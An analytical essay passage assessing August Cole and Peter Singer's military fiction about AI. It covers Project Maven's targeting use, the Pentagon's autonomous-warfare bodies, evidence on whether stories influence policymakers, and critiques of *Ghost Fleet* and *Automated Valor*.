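In their interview about *Ghost Fleet*, Singer and Cole sound much less enthusiastic about AI. They complain that too many of its "acolytes" resemble those of the 1990s, who believed that new sensors, networks and precise weapons had brought about a revolution in military affairs. They particularly criticize the promise that AI will lift the fog of war. They argue that AI systems have built-in flaws in the quality of their data, the conclusions they reach and how they share information, and that America's adversaries are already working on ways to exploit these flaws.

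The warning goes back to *Ghost Fleet*, in which American forces lose the opening battles partly because their advanced equipment fails them. Cole repeated it in *Automated Valor*, where an enemy AI gets inside the crew's commander. It also applies to his own work with Husain, where he sounds rather like an acolyte in calling an AI revolution a near-term certainty and expecting swarms to decide wars.

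The cautious novel came before the confident essays, so Cole doesn't seem to have simply changed his mind. His co-authors may partly explain the difference, since he is warier with Singer than with Husain, though two essays are limited evidence. In the 2025 interview, he and Singer still want some things to happen quickly. They say the American military regards its older major weapons as "apex predators" while its enemies have learned to hunt them with AI and drones.

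Cole's urgency and caution are most compatible in "Left of Beep", the piece he wrote alone. Willie's job is to find out quickly how AI fails, and an army could hire many people like him while still being slow to give its own software any power over weapons. The essays with Husain are about buying and building quickly, so the 2025 warning applies to them much more directly.

### What the Pentagon has built

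American commanders now describe the battlefield much as Cole did, though the AI advisers in his stories are harder to find. In *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’* (2026), Harper reports that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said troops must assume that autonomous systems will hunt them and that the enemy will jam their signals and track their movements in real time.

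The Pentagon had used a similar name before he did. In April 2017 it set up the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven, to speed up its own use of machine learning, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* (2025). A newer body, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, belongs to Special Operations Command and has taken over Replicator, a Biden-era drone programme, the Pentagon told The Washington Times (2025). An official told Task & Purpose that the group is meant to mass-produce unmanned systems quickly. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported that the Pentagon asked Congress to raise the group's budget from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion in a single year. In September the group's director did not know whether the money would come, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns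 me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* (2026).

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. It should start work late in 2027, according to *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* (Trevithick, 2026). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a first set of deadlines for organising it. The closest match to Cole's idea may be Task Force Easy, whose stated aim is "adaptation dominance" in drone technology (Vincent, *U.S. military debuts new Task Force Easy to enable drone tech*, 2026). Cole's group was also meant to adapt quickly, but he wanted it to work on defeating the enemy's AI, and most of this new money is for American drones.

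### Maven and the argument about speed

Project Maven is the best-documented case of a military adopting AI quickly. It began as software to pick out objects in drone video, at a time when five people might watch one screen all day and still miss things. It grew into the Maven Smart System, a digital map that combines about 179 streams of data and helps staff choose targets. Every American combatant command now has it, the journalist Katrina Manson tells Jon Bateman in an interview, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026).

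Manson's account of Ukraine in early 2022 is the best evidence for Cole's proposal. The software was poor at first because nobody had prepared it for snow or Russian tanks. American staff in Europe, doing Willie's job from a headquarters, collected more satellite images, called Microsoft and Amazon to demand better algorithms, and had them retrained overnight. Before long, the Ukrainians were sometimes attacking targets seconds after the Americans found them.

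Her figures for Iran support the other side. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of this year's campaign and 7,800 by late March. They used Maven and Anthropic's language model, Claude. Claude sped up the work around each decision but did not search images for targets. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. Many teams share the work and planners choose some targets in advance, so the figure doesn't show that anyone skipped a check. But it measures only speed, so nobody can tell from it how many of the targets were the right ones or whether hitting them brought the end of the war any closer.

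The hardest objection for Cole to meet is that fast software doesn't improve the judgement of the people who approve its suggestions, so human approval can become a formality long before anyone decides to abolish it. Bateman thinks this happened in Gaza, where AI produced targets faster than the Israeli military could responsibly handle them. Kunertova, writing about NATO for the Atlantic Council, concludes that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability but leaves more room for human error and miscalculation.

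The best reply is that waiting doesn't remove the faults. Laboratory work had not prepared Maven for snow, and an enemy who keeps changing his methods will keep causing problems that testing did not reveal. A force that waits for a finished system will get one built for the previous war. This is a convincing argument for putting software and the people who can repair it close to the fighting, but a much weaker one for letting the software set the pace of the strikes.

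Cole's premise that knowledge fails to reach the front has also gained some support. Manson reports that the Pentagon tried to put Maven's image recognition on drones so that the drones could find Chinese warships by themselves. The software sometimes recognised a destroyer, but the effort largely failed. Algorithms arrived late, each type of drone needed separate work, offices fought one another and companies preferred their own software. An adviser with a platoon could have reported these problems but not fixed them.

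Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, argues that headquarters now most lack the willingness to say no, not time. The direct line from advisers to senior commanders in Cole's plan might help. Cole meant it for advisers who find that a unit is unprepared for the enemy's AI, but an adviser could also use it to tell a general to switch off the general's own AI.

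## What a short story can show about AI in war

Cole and Singer think an adviser could convey that warning to a general better with a story than with a memo. They claim that stories make difficult research understandable, move readers to act, spread more widely than reports and expose problems that analysts overlook. The evidence for these claims is uneven, and hardly any of it comes from tests of Cole's own stories.

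### Understanding and persuasion

In their 2020 article, Cole and Singer rely on the idea of "synthetic experiences" from the political scientists Daniel and Musgrave (2017). In *Synthetic Experiences*, Daniel and Musgrave argue that people process a story as if they were witnessing its events, so it can change their beliefs, reinforce them or displace what they learned elsewhere. Cole and Singer write that studies "find" such experiences to be at least as powerful an influence on policymakers as academic sources. Daniel and Musgrave more cautiously proposed a theory and used a case study of the novelist Tom Clancy to show that it was plausible, but they did not measure the effect.

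The theory also fits awkwardly with the claim about understanding. In a passage that appears in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Tom Clancy Novels Shaped American Foreign Policy* (2018), Daniel and Musgrave argue that fiction influences readers through their inward experience of a fictional world, accurate or not, rather than by delivering facts. If so, the facts that Cole and Singer mix into their fiction aren't necessary for its influence, and readers will accept an imaginary weapon as easily as a real one.

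Psychologists have studied this kind of immersion for decades, usually by asking people to rate how absorbed they were on a seven-point scale. Green and Appel's review, *Narrative Transportation* (2024), links immersion to changes in attitudes and beliefs. Green and Appel are wary of evidence from brain scans because one region of the brain does many jobs. Cole and Singer's remark that stories engage both sides of the brain therefore adds little. Green and Appel also think that readers whose own experience contradicts a story are likely to turn critical and lose their immersion. A tank officer will therefore notice a bad tank scene, but no officer has served under an AI commander, so Cole's readers have the least protection against his mistakes about AI, the subject he most wants to teach them about.

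Cole and Singer cite no test of whether officers learn more from a story than from a report containing the same facts, though such a test would be inexpensive to run.

There is better evidence that a story can reach decision-makers. Ronald Reagan read Clancy's *Red Storm Rising* to prepare for the Reykjavik summit with Mikhail Gorbachev and recommended it to Margaret Thatcher as a guide to Soviet intentions. Griffin (2018) argues in *The Good Guys Win* that fiction helped Reagan put information in context and imagine the near future. Daniel and Musgrave cite Griffin's view that the novel gave Reagan some of his confidence in proposing to abolish nuclear weapons. Senator Dan Quayle quoted evidence Clancy had invented for the same book as proof that anti-satellite weapons were useful.

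In *Popular Culture Matters*, a symposium on the article, Sabaratnam, Hudson and colleagues (2019) doubt that this amounts to much. David Sylvan says people may have read Clancy because they already agreed with him. Kathleen Brennan argues that the case is too conspicuous to teach us much, and Valerie Hudson doubts that politicians' own statements can separate the effect of one story from the effects of all the others they know. Daniel and Musgrave reply that they have supplied a mechanism that others can test, and they leave the size of the effect to later research. Moving readers to act is only good if the story is right, as an example Hudson picks out from their article shows. The television series *24* showed torture working, and this influenced American military interrogators so strongly that officials begged the producers, without success, to show it failing.

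The closest thing to a measurement of fiction's effect on opinion is a survey about autonomous weapons. ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence institute, quotes the writer Paul Scharre, who wonders whether people would fear such weapons at all without the *Terminator* films. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this and summarised the results for Good Authority, a political science site. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans for their views on autonomous weapons and which popular films and series they had seen. Half answered the film questions first, so that they had science fiction in mind when they gave their views. Young and Carpenter also checked whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's answers.

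Neither the phrase nor the order of the questions had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had watched a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and answering the film questions first made the most devoted viewers even more opposed.

Nobody in this experiment read a story, so it doesn't test useful fiction directly. The link with heavy viewing is also only a correlation, since people who already distrust machines may enjoy films in which machines go wrong. But the result counts against assuming that a story influences everyone. Officers who choose to read a war story in *Proceedings* may resemble the devoted viewers, in which case Cole could influence them quite strongly and their colleagues very little. For *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners against autonomous weapons and observed their events.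 Someone could use the same method to study Cole's influence on the people who commission and read his work.

### What *Ghost Fleet* changed

The claim that stories spread has good independent support, at least for the novel *Ghost Fleet*. Colonel Mark Jacobsen, who reviewed it for Air University in 2023, reports that numerous commanders asked their subordinates to read it. Thomas-Noone, in *Book review Ghost Fleet*, noted that defence analysts were paying it more attention than fiction usually gets. There is much less evidence for the short work. *Automated Valor* led to a podcast interview and a review by somebody who had worked with Cole.

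The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which advised the American government on cybersecurity, is a more promising case. In 2020 it opened its 182-page report with a short story about a congressional aide after a series of cyberattacks on Washington, because it feared that legislators would ignore the rest. But the commission did not issue a version without the story, so there is nothing to compare the report with.

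Claims about what *Ghost Fleet* caused rest mostly on its authors' word. By 2020 they said that more than 75 military and government organisations, including the White House, the CIA and NATO, had invited them to brief on the book. They also say it led to several investigations, which they don't name. New Lines Magazine's *The Imagined Intelligence Seducing the Military* reports three investigations, along with changes to military training and testimony before Congress, and attributes all of this to the authors' public statements.

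In their most detailed example, an admiral yawned in a secure Pentagon meeting room because he had stayed up late reading *Ghost Fleet*. One of the novel's disasters involved his own programme, and an endnote cited existing research on the danger. Another admiral promised to look into it, and an investigation eventually followed. If the account is accurate, the novel was useful because it brought that research to someone with the power to act. Without the endnote, the story might only have worried him.

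Cole and Singer also say that the US Navy named a $3.6 billion programme of uncrewed ships "Ghost Fleet". They cite a 2019 news report whose headline uses the name, but a shared name is weak evidence of influence, because "ghost" is an obvious word for a ship with nobody aboard. The novel's old warships have crews, so even if the name came from the book, the plot gave the navy little reason to buy uncrewed ships.

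By 2025 Singer and Cole had worked with over 60 partners. Published commissions confirm that many armed forces want these stories, but they don't prove that the stories work. The two also say that their method has helped make the case for "literally billion-dollar investments" that would not otherwise have won approval. This is their largest claim and the hardest to check, because they identify neither the investments nor the people who changed their minds. *Ghost Fleet* obviously succeeded in drawing attention to China, but it had help, because Washington, as Jacobsen notes, was already pushing to shift its forces towards the Pacific when the book came out.

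### Magic, and theories of war

Jacobsen likes how *Ghost Fleet* stimulates the imagination, but he criticizes it and two later novels about war with China for giving new technology a "magical quality", especially in cyber operations and autonomous systems. He calls this deeply misleading. He also objects that each novel contains a theory of how wars are won, which readers absorb without a chance to examine it. In *Ghost Fleet*, the risk of nuclear escalation is nearly absent, and the story ends with a shot from an electromagnetic railgun, as if one shot could decide a world war. Jacobsen sees this as the familiar American habit of expecting grit and better machines to amount to a strategy.

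New Lines makes a related charge in the title of its article, that FICINT is "seducing" the military, and presents the genre as something that now shapes strategic planning. But if Cole and Singer have exaggerated their influence, they have also exaggerated the danger that these critics describe.

Singer and Cole usually defend their stories by saying that they aren't predicting anything. In the preface to *Stories from Tomorrow* (2021), a collection for the British defence ministry, they write that each story is not even "reflective of the most likely future". This doesn't answer Jacobsen, who knows that such authors disclaim prediction and objects to what they assume. The disclaimer is also hard to reconcile with the list they keep of "Ghost Fleet moments" that have come true. Singer was more confident still in *Peter W. Singer on Ghost Fleet, China and Strategy* (2015), where he told The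 Diplomat that the drones flying beside piloted jets in *Ghost Fleet* were no "weird, sci-fi speculation", since the US Air Force planned to have them.

Their other reply is stronger. In 2025 they complained that an American military professor had misread them as techno-optimists, when the novel warns that misplaced faith in technology leads to disaster. The first half of *Ghost Fleet* supports them, since America's best equipment fails almost at once, but the railgun is evidence for Jacobsen. It was a real programme when they wrote, so it met their rule against vaporware, but the navy later gave it up. Singer and Cole list this among the moments that came true, because the navy retired the gun "too early". A simpler reading is that the novel's war is won with a weapon that never entered service.

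### *Automated Valor* by its own rules

Cole and Singer published their rules two years after *Automated Valor*, but they present the story as an example of the method, so it is fair to judge it by those rules. It follows several of them well. The story is set in a real port about twenty years in the future, and small things keep going wrong. The crew have no spare air filters, and the driver suggests using their last half-roll of toilet paper instead. The rocket that damages the vehicle also sends Churchill into a software update that JoJo can't stop.

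The story's technology is harder to accept as plausible. An AI like Churchill, which plans a fight and issues orders, was a stretch in 2018 but not absurd. Researchers now use wargames to study AI in command and staff work, the subject of *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026). That paper opens with a fictional scene of its own, which it describes as likely and not distant. On a generous reading, Churchill's planning ability was in development.

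In the text at the U.S. Naval Institute, Cole calls Churchill a "sentient system", meaning a conscious one. No army was known to be developing such a system in 2018, and there was no agreed test for whether a system was conscious. The "artificial general intelligences" that control citizenship, meaning software with human-like ability across most kinds of thinking, are a less clear case because companies were already trying to build them in 2018.

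Most of the plot would work just as well if Churchill were clever software with no inner life, but the ending would not. When Churchill reports that a captured system is "still resisting", Cole wants readers to feel that a comrade is in enemy hands. If that system has no inner life, the crew are risking their lives for a stolen computer and should destroy it instead. The story's hardest moral question therefore depends on machines having inner lives, the one piece of its technology with no research behind it.

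Some of the weapons are also magical in Jacobsen's sense. The hired gunship flies at 80,000 feet and fires darts that a spring and gravity accelerate to hypersonic speed, at least five times the speed of sound. A dart falling from that height would reach only about twice the speed of sound, even with no air resistance. The spring would have to supply most of the remaining speed, unless the aircraft was already flying extremely fast. Cole credits the idea behind the weapon to the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle. Writing an endnote might have exposed the problem, but the online text has none. *Ghost Fleet* has more than 400, according to Discover's *Ghost Fleet's Fiction Aims to Shape Minds on Future Wars*.

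Cole's plot helps the AI in a similar way. When the Chinese cracker attacks Churchill, the crew have to carry on with a commander they can't trust, which is the problem a real army would most want to solve. Then Churchill recovers by itself, and Cole never explains how. He also leaves out how the British Army tested Churchill before giving it soldiers, how often it is wrong and who can remove it from command. An officer deciding whether to field such a system would ask about these first.

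The story has the same strategic gap that Jacobsen found in *Ghost Fleet*. British and Chinese troops are killing each other over a port, and both countries have nuclear weapons, but the only reference to them is a picture of a mushroom cloud that Sticky sends as a joke. Cole chose to keep this short story inside one vehicle, so it can't cover everything, but a reader could easily conclude that nuclear powers can fight small wars with robots and keep them small.

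### Stories to order

According to Task & Purpose's *The Future of Warfighting?*, the British Army asked Cole what the operating environment would look like in the 2030s. He answered with a story in which the army's soldiers are bait and their commander can't be trusted, which shows that a commissioned story doesn't have to flatter the army that commissioned it.

*Stories from Tomorrow* better shows what a customer can influence. The defence ministry's science laboratory, Dstl, identified the technologies and supplied research and experts, and the Crown owns the copyright. A disclaimer says that the stories may challenge established thinking and do not represent ministry policy. In the first of the eight, an enemy with quantum technology routs a British force despite its AI defences. A Royal Marine who survived recalls that the enemy's computers could "compress time" and that their data was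 in several places at once, so that submarines instantly knew what drones had seen. Quantum physics doesn't allow this, because linked particles can't carry a message by themselves. The mistake is plausible for a marine who isn't a physicist, but the ministry historian interviewing her doesn't correct it.

The ministry was willing to pay for a story in which Britain loses, but it loses because it has fallen behind in research. In the preface, Singer and Cole praise the "visionary pre-war investments in research" that gave the country radar before the Battle of Britain. Investing in research may well be good advice, but it is also advice that a research laboratory would be glad to hear. When the customer picks the technology and provides the experts, the rule about doing research no longer works as an outside check, because most of the research for the story comes from people who believe in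 the programme.

The US Army has gone further with *Task Force Talon*, a book-length story about a young officer defending an allied country. Singer and Cole describe it as a way to share lessons from the army's Field Manual 3-0, recent wars, exercises and the army's own innovation efforts. A lieutenant may well remember the doctrine better after reading it in a story. But writers who set out to teach a manual are unlikely to notice if it is wrong. To find out, an army would do better to commission a second story from one of the manual's critics.
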